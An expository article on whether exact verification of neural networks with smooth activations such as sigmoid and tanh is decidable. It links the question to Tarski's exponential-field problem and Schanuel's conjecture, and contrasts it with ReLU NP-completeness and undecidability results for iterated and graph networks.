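# Undecidable, conditionally decidable or intractable: what is known about verifying neural networks with smooth activations

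## Verification queries and the words for how hard they are

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that a trained network meets its specification on every input from some region, whereas testing covers only a sample. The specification might require that small changes to a photograph never change its label, or that a controller's output never exceeds a safe limit. Whether a computer can settle such questions exactly, and how long it needs, depends heavily on the nonlinear functions inside the network. The main theoretical questions have answers for piecewise-linear functions. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, papers variously describe exact verification as undecidable, open, decidable if a certain conjecture holds, or merely hard. These are different claims, and some definitions are needed to distinguish them.

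### Networks and activation functions

A feedforward network sends a vector of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix A of weights, adds a vector b of biases, and applies a nonlinear *activation function* f to every entry, which gives the next layer's input, f(A·x + b). The output layer often leaves f out. Theorists take the weights and biases to be rational numbers because an algorithm needs a finite description of the network. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, encodes each number in binary as a numerator and a denominator. The inputs, however, range over all real numbers, and the network computes with them exactly, without the rounding that happens on a chip.

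Three activation functions matter here:

- ReLU(x) = max(0, x)
- sigmoid: σ(x) = exp(x) / (exp(x) + 1)
- hyperbolic tangent: tanh(x) = (exp(x) − exp(−x)) / (exp(x) + exp(−x))

ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. The sigmoid, σ, rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh from −1 to 1. Since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, adjusting the weights and biases, while keeping them rational, turns a tanh network into a sigmoid network and vice versa. A method that decides every query about one kind of network can therefore decide every query about the other.

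### The verification query

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, state the problem as deciding, for a network N and a property P of its inputs and outputs, whether there exist real vectors x and y such that N(x) = y and P(x, y) holds. The property usually consists of a region for the input and a condition on the output. A *verification query* is thus an existential sentence, which consists of "there exist real numbers such that" followed by a condition with no further quantifiers.

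Engineers normally want a statement of the opposite form, that every input in some box is safe. This is true exactly when "some input in this box is unsafe" is false, so a verifier searches for an unsafe input and proves safety by showing that none exists. A "yes" comes with a counterexample that anyone can run through the network, while a "no" has to cover infinitely many inputs. Robustness can be verified the same way, by putting two copies of the network in one query and searching for two nearby inputs that get different labels. A few properties need separate treatment because they alternate quantifiers. For example, a network can produce every possible output if for every output y there exists an input x that the network maps to y.

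Here is a small query in full. Take a network with two inputs and a single sigmoid neuron, N(x₁, x₂) = 4·σ(x₁ − x₂), and suppose its output must stay below 3 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The query is whether this fails, that is, whether there exist real numbers x₁, x₂, z, h and y such that

- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1,
- z = x₁ − x₂,
- h = σ(z),
- y = 4·h and y ≥ 3.

Every line is linear except h = σ(z). To remove the sigmoid, multiply out its definition and put this in place of that line:

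(exp(z) + 1)·h = exp(z)

The two are equivalent because exp(z) + 1 is never zero. For tanh, the corresponding equation is (exp(2z) + 1)·h = exp(2z) − 1. Writing one such equation per neuron, with fresh variables each time, turns a query about a sigmoid or tanh network of any size into a sentence about real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. A ReLU neuron needs no exponential and no product of two variables, because h = ReLU(z) can be written as "either z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or z > 0 and h = z".

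The example can easily be settled by hand. For y to reach 3, h must reach 3/4, which happens only if exp(z) ≥ 3. Since z is at most 1, the query reduces to whether e ≥ 3. Because e is about 2.718, the network is safe, and its largest output is 4e/(e + 1), about 2.924. If the threshold were 2.9, the answer would be yes, with the input (1, 0) as a counterexample. In deeper networks the exponentials are nested, and the verifier may have to compare a rational threshold with a number for which nobody has a usable formula.

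### Whether an algorithm exists

A verifier is *sound* if every answer it gives is correct. For example, a tool is sound if it computes a guaranteed upper bound on the output, reports "safe" when the bound is below the threshold, and otherwise reports "unknown". A verifier is *complete* if it answers every query in finite time, where "unknown" does not count as an answer. Completeness alone is of little use, since a program that reports "safe" for every network is complete. These definitions slightly sharpen those of Isac and colleagues. Other papers use "complete" for weaker guarantees, which causes some of the confusion in the literature.

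In computability theory, a problem is a family of yes/no questions, called instances, each of which can be described by a finite string. A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. For example, Alfred Tarski proved that it is decidable whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. For verification queries, "decidable" means that a sound and complete verifier exists.

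A problem is *undecidable* if someone has proved that no such algorithm exists. Replacing "real numbers" with "integers" in the previous example gives Hilbert's tenth problem, which Yuri Matiyasevich showed to be undecidable in 1970. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, collects many more cases and traces them all back to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

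A problem is *semi-decidable* if an algorithm confirms every yes-instance in finite time but may run forever on no-instances. The halting problem is semi-decidable because one can run the program and wait for it to stop. The question of whether some input in a box gives a sigmoid network an output strictly above 3 is also semi-decidable. A program can go through the rational points of the box, compute their outputs to more and more digits, and stop once one output certainly exceeds 3. If no output does, the search never ends. If a second algorithm confirms every no-instance in finite time, running the two in parallel decides the problem.

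All these words apply only to families of questions. Poonen remarks that for a single yes/no question, an algorithm that outputs the right answer always exists, even if nobody knows which algorithm it is, because one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" is correct. The physics paper *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) shows why the same holds for any finite list of queries. With ν instances there are 2^ν possible sets of answers, each set corresponds to a program that looks the answers up in a table, and one of those programs is right on every instance. Verifying one particular network against one particular specification therefore cannot be undecidable in this sense.

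Some infinite families of queries are also decidable for trivial reasons. One such family fixes a sigmoid network and a closed box with rational corners, and varies only the threshold c over the rational numbers. The output has a largest value M on the box, and a program can approximate M to any precision. If M is irrational, a close enough approximation will show whether it is above or below c. If M is rational, a program with M written into it can compare the two directly. One of these programs answers every query in the family, though it may be impossible to tell which. General verification is difficult because it requires one algorithm that works for all networks.

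Logicians also call a single statement "undecidable" when a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute it; Poonen prefers the word "independent" for this second sense. The two senses are related, because if a problem is undecidable, then under mild conditions on the axioms, infinitely many of its instances have an answer that those axioms can neither prove nor refute.

### Open and conditionally decidable problems

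A problem is *open* if nobody has proved it decidable or undecidable. The standard example, and the one that matters for smooth networks, is deciding T_exp, the set of all true first-order sentences about the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. First-order means that the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" range over real numbers. Tarski proved in 1951 that the corresponding set without the exponential function is decidable, and in the same work he asked whether T_exp is too. Nobody has yet answered this unconditionally. Every sigmoid or tanh query, rewritten as above, is a sentence that is either in T_exp or not, so an algorithm that decides T_exp would be a sound and complete verifier for these networks.

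A problem is *conditionally decidable* if its decidability follows from an unproved conjecture. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that the decidability of T_exp follows from Schanuel's conjecture. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) recounts this result and gives a new proof, which also needs the conjecture.

Schanuel's conjecture dates from the 1960s and concerns accidental relations between numbers and their exponentials. It applies to any k complex numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that a combination of them with rational coefficients is zero only when every coefficient is zero. The conjecture is that among these k numbers and their k exponentials there are always k that together satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients. In *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's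 Conjecture*, Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues derive from it that no such equation links e and π, which mathematicians expect but have not been able to prove. The conjecture was still unproved in November 2026, when *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* derived a weak version of it from a theorem of Ax.

A problem can be both open and conditionally decidable, as T_exp is, and it may turn out to be undecidable if the condition is false. This happened with the tiling problem. In 1961 Hao Wang asked whether copies of a given finite set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover the plane so that touching edges match. He conjectured that any set that can cover the plane can do so in a repeating pattern. He noticed that this would make the problem decidable, because an algorithm could search at the same time for a repeating pattern and for a finite square that the tiles cannot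 fill. The problem was conditionally decidable for five years, until Robert Berger proved it undecidable and so refuted the conjecture. Specialists have far better reasons to believe Schanuel's conjecture than anyone had to believe Wang's, but the proof that T_exp is decidable still depends on it.

### How the running time grows

A decidable problem can still take too long to solve. Running time is measured by how it grows with the size of the instance, which for a network means roughly the number of neurons plus the digits in the weights. Much of the loose wording about smooth networks comes from confusing decidability with running time. Tarski's theory of the real numbers without the exponential is decidable, but according to Bollig the original algorithm had a running time beyond any fixed tower of exponentials, and later researchers brought it down to doubly exponential time. Such a problem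 is called *intractable*, meaning that it can be solved in principle, but the time needed grows too fast for the algorithm to be useful on large instances.

The usual evidence of intractability is NP-hardness. The class NP contains the problems for which every instance with the answer yes has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of NP. Problems that are both NP-hard and in NP are *NP-complete*. One example is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems, but this depends on P ≠ NP, which nobody had proved by late November 2026. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International,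 2026) described it then as a major unsolved question.

ReLU networks are the point of comparison because both the decidability and the complexity of verifying them are known. With linear constraints on inputs and outputs, the problem is decidable and NP-complete. It is decidable because one can check every pattern of active and inactive neurons. An active ReLU neuron passes its input on and an inactive one outputs zero, so the network is linear on the inputs that produce a given pattern. For each pattern, the query is therefore a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns to check.

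The pattern also serves as the short certificate that membership in NP requires. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, used it to repair an earlier proof by Guy Katz and colleagues, who had taken the unsafe input itself as the certificate without showing that an input with few enough digits exists. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. It is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. A sigmoid has no linear pieces to enumerate, so this argument fails for smooth networks.

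NP-hardness is only a lower bound. The halting problem is NP-hard, since any problem a program can solve translates easily into a question about whether a program stops. A proof that verifying some class of sigmoid networks is NP-hard therefore leaves open whether any algorithm can verify that class.

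## Undecidable: what must be proved, and which networks it has been proved for

An undecidability proof usually consists of a *reduction* from a problem already known to be undecidable. The reduction is a program that converts every instance of the known problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer. If an algorithm decided the new problem, running the conversion and then the algorithm would decide the known problem, which is impossible. NP-hardness proofs also use reductions, but they start from a hard, decidable problem.

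Sigmoid queries translate into questions about T_exp, but a proof that T_exp is undecidable would not settle whether sigmoid queries are decidable, because an algorithm might still decide all the sentences that come from networks.

Alan Turing proved the halting problem undecidable directly. All programs can be numbered. If an algorithm could tell whether any program p halts on any input x, a programmer could use it to write a program H that halts on input x exactly when program x does not halt on input x. H would then halt on its own number exactly when it does not halt on that number, so no such algorithm exists.

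The same difficulty arises for integer equations. As Poonen explains, Matiyasevich completed a proof that for every set of integers that a program can list, there is a polynomial p(t, x₁, …, xₙ) with integer coefficients such that an integer a belongs to the set exactly when p(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has a solution in integers. If all programs are numbered, the numbers of those that halt form such a set, since one can run all the programs in parallel and print each one's number when it stops. An algorithm that decided which of these equations have integer solutions would therefore also decide which programs halt.

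### How sine brings the integers back

Over the real numbers, polynomial equations are decidable. The equation 2x + 4y = 1 has real solutions, such as x = 1/2 and y = 0, but no integer solutions, because the left side would be even. A formula about real numbers could express the integer question if it could force x and y to be integers, and sine makes this possible:

1. sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is an integer.
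2. So p(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has an integer solution exactly when there exist real numbers x₁, …, xₙ with p(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 and sin(πx₁) = 0, …, sin(πxₙ) = 0.
3. If the language has no symbol for π, add "there exists a real number q with 3 < q < 4 and sin(q) = 0" and write q in place of π. The only such number is π.
4. An algorithm for existential sentences with addition, multiplication and sine would therefore decide Hilbert's tenth problem, so none exists.

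Daniel Richardson published a theorem of this kind in 1968, two years before Matiyasevich's result. It concerns expressions built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2, a variable x and the functions sin and exp by addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition. No algorithm can decide whether such an expression is negative for some value of x. If the expressions may also use the absolute value, no algorithm can decide whether one equals zero for every x.

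The theorem includes the exponential function because, according to Poonen, Richardson had to start from equations in which integers may also appear as exponents, the only ones known to be undecidable at the time. After 1970 the exponential was no longer needed, and Miklós Laczkovich later removed π as well. The proof still needed sine, which matters when a paper cites Richardson for a network that contains no sine.

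Poonen's modern version takes a polynomial p from Matiyasevich's theorem and considers the function

L(x) = −2 + 4·p(a, x)² + G(a, x)·(sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₙ)),

where G is a positive polynomial that grows very fast. At an integer solution of p(a, x) = 0, both added terms vanish and L equals −2. At any other integer point, p(a, x) is a nonzero integer, so L is at least 2. Between integer points, the sine terms multiplied by G keep L above 1, except very close to a solution. So L either exceeds 1 everywhere or falls to −2 somewhere, and no algorithm can tell which from a. Since a wide gap separates the two cases, the difficulty does not come from borderline values. It comes from having to search an infinite region.

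The reduction fails on a bounded box. If x must lie between −B and B, then sin(πx) = 0 has at most 2B + 1 solutions. The formula is then true exactly when the equation has an integer solution of size at most B, which a program can check by trying every combination. Choosing a separate box for each equation does not save the reduction, because a program that could compute a large enough box would decide Hilbert's tenth problem. Bounding only some of the variables does not block the reduction, since x·y = 1 with x between 0 and 1 lets y grow without limit. In a feedforward network with continuous activations and a closed input box, however, every intermediate value stays bounded.

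Blanchard and Hieronymi (2022), in *Decidability bounds for Presburger arithmetic extended by sine*, record that the theory of the real numbers with multiplication, the exponential function and sine restricted to a bounded interval is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, had asked whether existential sentences with sine remain undecidable when every variable is bounded, and thought it plausible that they do. If the sentences use only addition, multiplication and sine, undecidability would contradict Schanuel's conjecture.

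The reduction also has to multiply variables that have no bounds. Blanchard and Hieronymi prove that, again under Schanuel's conjecture, the theory of the real numbers with order, addition and the full sine function, but without multiplication, is decidable. A trained network with sine activations multiplies its variables only by fixed rational weights. If the conditions on its inputs and outputs are linear, every query about it therefore belongs to that theory and is conditionally decidable, even without an input box. In training, by contrast, the unknown weights multiply the activations. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* proves that training is equivalent to the existential theory of the reals with the activation function added, which is undecidable for sine.

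### Networks with undecidable queries

Several problems about neural networks are nevertheless provably undecidable, even with ReLU activations. In each case something other than the activation function is unbounded.

Verification can become undecidable when a network is run repeatedly, with its output fed back in as its next input. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study ReLU networks that map four numbers between 0 and 1 to four such numbers and have at most four neurons in each hidden layer. Their reachability problem is to decide whether some starting point in one region ever reaches another region, with both regions defined by linear inequalities with rational coefficients. This problem is undecidable when the number of passes is unlimited.

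The proof converts a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a network that imitates it. The machine's tape is a string of bits, and the construction stores each half of the tape as the digits of a single number. Bournez and colleagues write this number in base 4, using the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1, so the bits 0110 become 0.1331. This leaves a gap between numbers that start with 1 and numbers that start with 3, so a few ReLU neurons can read the first digit exactly. Base 2 would leave no gap, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, and no continuous function could read the first digit. Moving along the tape means multiplying or dividing by 4 and adjusting a digit.

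One coordinate holds the tape to the left of the machine's head, another holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, and a third serves as scratch space. The fourth flags inputs that do not encode any tape, a problem that arises only in verification. These points make up most of an input region such as a box, and one of them might reach the target by accident. No continuous function can convert all of them into valid tapes, because any continuous map from a convex region into the set of valid encodings is constant. The network therefore raises a warning value in the fourth coordinate whenever it reads an invalid digit, and never lowers it again.

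How hard the problem is depends on the limit on the number of passes, T:

- If the instance gives T in unary, so that a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols, reachability is NP-complete.
- If the instance gives T in binary, so that ten digits are enough for a limit of 1,000, it is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponential time in place of polynomial time.
- If there is no limit, it is RE-complete, which means that it is semi-decidable and as hard as every other semi-decidable problem, including the halting problem.

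The problem is undecidable even when the input is a single starting point with rational coordinates. It is undecidable even for one fixed network. A universal Turing machine, which can run any program, yields a network for which no algorithm can decide which starting points reach the target. For a single pass through a width-4 ReLU network, Bournez and colleagues prove only NP-completeness.

A neural-network controller reads the state of a physical system, called the plant, and chooses a control input. The plant then moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. In 2024, Schilling and Zimmermann proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide whether such a system ever reaches a given set of states. Their proof is a reduction from the halting problem for two-counter machines, which is undecidable. A two-counter machine is a program that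 has two counters, each holding a natural number. Its instructions can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is zero.

The controller's three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and one pass through the network carries out one instruction. ReLU suits this task because ReLU(c − 1) subtracts 1 from a counter c without going below zero, and ReLU(n − k + 1) − 2·ReLU(n − k) + ReLU(n − k − 1) equals 1 when the line number n is k and 0 for every other whole number. The plant only passes the controller's output back as the next state. The problem stays undecidable with integer weights, six hidden layers and a single initial state, or even with one hidden layer if the network may have more inputs and outputs. The number of control steps is unbounded, and the counters can grow without limit as the steps continue. For a fixed number of steps and a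 plant this simple, chaining copies of the controller gives an ordinary feedforward ReLU network, whose queries are decidable.

Verifying graph neural networks can be undecidable even for a single run, because their inputs have no fixed size. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) examines networks whose input is a graph with a vector of numbers attached to each node. Each layer uses a small ReLU network to compute a node's new vector from its old one and the sum of its neighbours' vectors. A graph classifier then adds up the vectors of all nodes and computes one output for the whole graph. No algorithm can decide, given such a classifier, whether there is a graph of any size that makes its output zero.

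Their reduction uses Post's correspondence problem. An instance is a set of blocks, each with one string of letters on top and another below, and the task is to decide whether some sequence of blocks, with repetitions allowed, spells the same word on top and below. With the blocks aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, the sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 gives aabbaaabb both times. The reduction encodes a solution as a graph with two chains of nodes, one node per letter, and builds a network that outputs zero only if every node fits with its neighbours. No program can compute in advance how long a solution might be, so none can limit the size of the graphs to search.

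Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem becomes decidable if the network classifies one chosen node instead of the whole graph and the number of neighbours per node has a limit. After k layers, the output depends only on nodes at most k steps away, so there are finitely many neighbourhood shapes to check, and each gives an ordinary ReLU query.

Undecidability results about networks are older than any of these proofs. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that recurrent networks with a piecewise-linear activation can simulate a universal Turing machine. Wiklicky's *On the Non-Existence of a Universal Learning Algorithm for Recurrent Neural Networks* (1993) used Hilbert's tenth problem to prove that no training algorithm can always find correct weights for a recurrent network.

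### Why none of this carries over to one pass through a sigmoid network

A verification query about a feedforward sigmoid network involves a fixed number of real inputs and neurons and a single pass through the network. A reduction from the halting problem could use a larger network for a longer program, but even a short program may run for any length of time before it halts. The reduction would therefore have to encode a run of any length in a network of fixed size. With sine, this is possible because sine can be used to define the integers.

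The real exponential function cannot define the integers. Logicians call a collection of functions on the real numbers *o-minimal* if every subset of the real line that a first-order formula can define with them is a finite union of points and intervals. Wilkie proved in 1996 that the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function have this property. Berarducci and Gallinaro outline the reasoning:

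1. Any set that a formula with the exponential can define is the projection, or shadow, of a set of solutions to an equation between polynomials in x₁, …, xₙ and their exponentials. This is Wilkie's contribution.
2. By an earlier theorem of Askold Khovanskii, the solutions of such an equation form finitely many connected pieces.
3. A projection cannot break a connected piece apart, so the defined set also has finitely many pieces.

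The integers form infinitely many pieces, so no formula with the real exponential can define them. Such a formula can't define the full sine function either, because its zeros form an infinite set of isolated points. This argument depends on working only with real numbers. *Exponential periods and o-minimality* (2020) points out that the complex exponential is not definable in any o-minimal structure. The complex exponential repeats with period 2πi, and sine can be defined from it.

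Sigmoid and tanh are definable from the real exponential, and so is any finite network that combines them with additions and multiplications by weights. The set of inputs at which such a network exceeds a threshold therefore has finitely many pieces, however deep the network is. Of the common activation functions checked in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025), only arctan and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU defined with the normal distribution, are not definable from the exponential.

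This rules out a reduction that defines the integers, but it does not prove decidability, as an example from Gao and colleagues shows. Each program has a corresponding number whose binary digits after the point are 0 while the program runs and 1 from the step at which it halts. A computer can calculate any digit of this number, but the number is zero exactly when the program never halts, so no algorithm can decide which of these numbers are zero. Adding these numbers as constants to ordinary real arithmetic makes the theory undecidable, although every definable set still has finitely many pieces.

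An undecidability proof for sigmoid networks could in principle convert each program into a network whose largest output equals the threshold exactly when the program never halts. This would work only if no algorithm could decide equalities between numbers built with exponentials, a possibility that mathematicians do not know how to exclude unconditionally. In a small example from Poonen, no algorithm is known that decides whether exp(exp(r)) + exp(s) + t = 0 for given rational numbers r, s and t. Schanuel's conjecture, if true, excludes accidental identities of this sort.

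### Undecidability would refute Schanuel's conjecture

The argument is short, and each step is either elementary or a theorem:

1. A program can translate every verification query about a sigmoid or tanh network with rational weights into a sentence that belongs to T_exp exactly when the answer is yes. The conditions on inputs and outputs may be any polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients.
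2. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, an algorithm decides every such sentence, by the theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie.
3. Running the translation and then the algorithm decides every query. So if Schanuel's conjecture is true, verification of these networks is decidable.
4. Therefore, if verification of these networks is undecidable, Schanuel's conjecture is false.

A proof that sigmoid verification is undecidable would therefore also disprove Schanuel's conjecture, one of the central conjectures of number theory. Such a proof is conceivable, but it would be famous mainly for disproving the conjecture. A paper that states undecidability as a known fact without mentioning Schanuel almost certainly misrepresents its source.

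Undecidability for sigmoid networks would also refute a weaker form of Schanuel's conjecture. Berarducci and Gallinaro note that Macintyre and Wilkie showed this weaker form to be equivalent to the decidability of T_exp. According to *On the Decidability of Monadic Theories of Arithmetic Predicates* (2024), the conjecture is needed only to guarantee that Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure stops, and any answer the procedure gives is correct even if the conjecture is false. If sigmoid verification were undecidable, the procedure would therefore run forever on some sigmoid query.

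A counterexample to Schanuel's conjecture would not show that T_exp is undecidable, because the weaker form, which is enough for decidability, might still hold. The translation in step 1 works for softplus, log(1 + exp(x)), because y = log(1 + exp(x)) is equivalent to exp(y) = 1 + exp(x). It is not available for GELU, which many language models use, so the argument does not cover every smooth activation.

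### What undecidability means for a tool builder

If a class of queries is undecidable, every sound tool leaves infinitely many of them unanswered, however much time and memory it has. If only finitely many answers were missing, a lookup table could supply them and the class would be decidable. For ReLU controllers with a single initial state and a trivial plant, the unanswered cases can all be safe systems, because step-by-step simulation eventually finds every failure but never ends when there is none.

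A tool can still prove many individual systems safe even though the general problem is undecidable. For a controller, the tool can look for an *invariant*, which is a set of states that contains every initial state and no bad state, and that the system cannot leave in one step. Such a set proves safety for any number of steps. If linear inequalities describe the set and the plant is linear, checking it takes only decidable queries about a single pass through the ReLU network. However, no method finds a suitable invariant for every safe controller.

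A builder can also pose an easier verification problem. Limiting the number of control steps, or the size of the input graphs, removes the source of undecidability in the ReLU problems above. For smooth functions, a builder can accept a small numerical tolerance. Gao and colleagues prove that when every variable is bounded, an algorithm can decide sentences with sine, exponentials and other computable functions up to any chosen positive error. This result doesn't depend on a conjecture, and it would still hold if exact sigmoid verification were proved undecidable.

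## Sigmoid and tanh networks: an open question with a conditional answer

It is not known whether a sound and complete verifier exists for sigmoid and tanh networks. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure for T_exp would serve as one. Conversely, if a verifier for these networks could be used to decide T_exp, then settling whether one exists would also answer Tarski's question of whether T_exp is decidable.

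### From a sigmoid network to a sentence about exponentials

In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) present a tool for control systems that use a sigmoid network as the controller. They first ask whether verifying the network alone is decidable. They consider properties of the form "if the input y satisfies ξ and the network maps y to u, then u satisfies ψ", where ξ and ψ may be any first-order formulas about real numbers with addition, multiplication and order. The input region can therefore be a box, a ball or another region with curved sides.

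In their translation, Ivanov and colleagues write one equation per neuron, as in the single-neuron example above. The language of T_exp has no fractions, so they take a common denominator d of all the weights and introduce a new variable z with d·z = y. A weight w then contributes the term (d·w)·z, where d·w is an integer. The result is a sentence of T_exp, which makes verification conditionally decidable. For some networks with a single hidden layer, they prove decidability without assuming the conjecture.

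The same translation covers several newer activation functions. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (2026) shows that the real exponential can define both SwiGLU, a gated activation common in language models, and Mish, which is x·tanh(log(1 + exp(x))). Mish looks complicated, but if E stands for exp(x), then y = Mish(x) is equivalent to

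y·((1 + E)² + 1) = x·((1 + E)² − 1).

### How the decision procedure works

Wilkie (1997) described the result as settling Tarski's question "conditionally". The procedure relies on a general fact about *complete* lists of axioms, which prove, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. If a program can write out a complete list of axioms that are all true of the real numbers, it can decide any sentence by generating every possible proof in turn until one ends in the sentence or its negation. Servi notes in a thesis on real exponentiation that the converse also holds, so finding such a list is equivalent to finding a decision algorithm. Tarski himself used the axiomatic approach for the real numbers without the exponential.

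Macintyre and Wilkie's axioms come in two parts, as Karimov and colleagues explain in their survey. One part is a computable list of general facts about the real numbers and the exponential function. The other consists of all true existential sentences. Together they are complete, but a program can't simply write out the true existential sentences, because it would first have to know which ones are true. The procedure therefore does three things in parallel:

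1. It lists the general axioms.
2. It derives the logical consequences of everything it has accepted so far.
3. It goes through all existential sentences, searches for a certificate that each one is true, and accepts the sentence when it finds one.

The procedure stops when it has accepted or derived either the given sentence or its negation. A verification query is an existential sentence, so the procedure answers "yes" with a certificate that an unsafe input exists, or "no" with a formal proof that none does.

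### Certifying that a solution exists

A program can rewrite any existential sentence as the claim that a single equation has a real solution:

p(x₁, …, xₙ, exp(x₁), …, exp(xₙ)) = 0,

where p is a polynomial with integer coefficients. It replaces a condition a < 0 by a + exp(t) = 0 with a new variable t, since exp takes exactly the positive values. It combines the conditions a = 0 and b = 0 into a² + b² = 0, and turns "a = 0 or b = 0" into a·b = 0. Let F(x) stand for the left side of the resulting equation.

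A sum of squares is never negative, so F can touch zero at a solution but not cross it. Computing F to more and more digits can't distinguish a true solution from a near miss, so the certificate needs another way to identify the solution. Wilkie proved that if F has a root, one of its roots, γ, is also a *nonsingular* root of some system of n equations of the same kind in the same n unknowns. Nonsingular means that the system's matrix of partial derivatives has a nonzero determinant at γ. Such a root is isolated, and Newton's method can find it.

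In one unknown, Newton's method replaces a guess α by α − F(α)/F′(α). Starting from 0.7 for the equation exp(x) − 2 = 0, it gives 0.69317 and then 0.693147181, which is ln 2 to nine decimal places. With several unknowns, the method multiplies by the inverse of the matrix of partial derivatives instead of dividing by F′. If a rational guess is good enough, standard tests can prove that exactly one true root lies within a stated distance of it, using a finite computation and without assuming any conjecture.

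The remaining task is the *zero test*, which must establish that F is exactly zero at the root Newton's method has located. Algebra can do this, for example, for the sentence "there exist x and y with exp(x) = 2, exp(y) = 4 and y = 2x".

1. The single equation is F(x, y) = (exp(x) − 2)² + (exp(y) − 4)² + (y − 2x)² = 0.
2. The program tries out many systems of two equations and eventually reaches exp(x) − 2 = 0 and y − 2x = 0. The determinant at the root is exp(x) = 2, so Newton's method can certify a root near (0.693, 1.386).
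3. At this root y = 2x, so exp(y) = exp(x)². With E for exp(x), F becomes (E − 2)² + (E² − 4)², which equals (E − 2)²·(1 + (E + 2)²). This is a multiple of E − 2, and E − 2 is zero at the root, so F is exactly zero there.

In general, the program looks for polynomials h, h₁, …, hₙ and r₁, …, rₙ with

h·p = r₁·h₁ + … + rₙ·hₙ,

such that γ is a nonsingular root of the system h₁ = … = hₙ = 0 and h is not zero at γ. The right side vanishes at γ, so the left side does too, and since h does not vanish there, p must. The program can check the identity by expanding both sides, and it can check that h is nonzero by computing enough digits. Berarducci and Gallinaro use the algebraic lemma that supplies such polynomials, and they note that Macintyre and Wilkie had used it as well.

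If Schanuel's conjecture is true, the search succeeds whenever F is zero at γ. The n coordinates of γ and their n exponentials satisfy n independent equations, so at most n of these 2n numbers can be free of polynomial relations with one another. If the coordinates are linearly independent over the rationals, the conjecture implies that at least n of the numbers are free in this sense, so there are exactly n. There can then be no additional independent relation, so any polynomial relation that holds at γ must follow from n such relations through an identity like the one above. If the coordinates are linearly dependent, as ln 2 and ln 4 are, a substitution such as y = 2x removes one unknown and the argument starts again.

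### If Schanuel's conjecture is false

The conjecture implies that no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients links ln 2 and ln 3, but nobody has proved this. Suppose such an equation did exist, say q(ln 2, ln 3) = 0. The sentence "there exist x and y with exp(x) = 2, exp(y) = 3 and q(x, y) = 0" would then be true. The program would locate the point (ln 2, ln 3) ≈ (0.693, 1.099) and could compute q there to a million digits and get only zeros. It would find no identity of the required form, because two polynomials can't account for three independent relations, so it might run forever.

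The procedure would not give a wrong answer, however, because the general axioms are true of the real numbers, the rules of logic derive only true sentences from true ones, and whatever Newton's test and the polynomial identity certify is true. Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure is therefore already a sound verifier for sigmoid networks, and it is also complete if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The user learns nothing from a run that has not finished, and the proof gives no useful bound on how long to wait.

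Not every algorithm that relies on Schanuel's conjecture is safe in this way. Karimov and colleagues point to an algorithm by Blanchard and Hieronymi for existential sentences about integers with addition and sine. It needs the conjecture for correctness as well as termination, so if the conjecture is false, it might decide some sentences wrongly. One therefore cannot tell from the phrase "decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds" whether to trust an answer that a program has already produced.

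### The weak Schanuel conjecture

Macintyre and Wilkie also identified exactly how much of Schanuel's conjecture is needed for decidability. Their *weak Schanuel conjecture* is that some program can take F and a system of n equations in n unknowns and compute a positive whole number η such that, at every nonsingular root γ of the system, either F(γ) = 0 or |F(γ)| > 1/η.

This guarantees a gap around zero, so a program can decide whether F(γ) is zero by computing it to within 1/(3η). A suitable η always exists because, by Khovanskii's theorem, the system has only finitely many nonsingular roots. F therefore takes only finitely many values at them, and one of the nonzero values is closest to zero. No one has proved that a program can compute η from the equations.

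The weak conjecture is equivalent to the decidability of T_exp. If a program can compute η, then the zero test always ends, and Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure decides every sentence. Conversely, if some algorithm decides T_exp, a program can try η = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and use the algorithm to check for each value whether every nonsingular root γ with |F(γ)| ≤ 1/η has F(γ) = 0. This condition is a first-order sentence, and it is true once η is large enough, so the search ends with a correct value.

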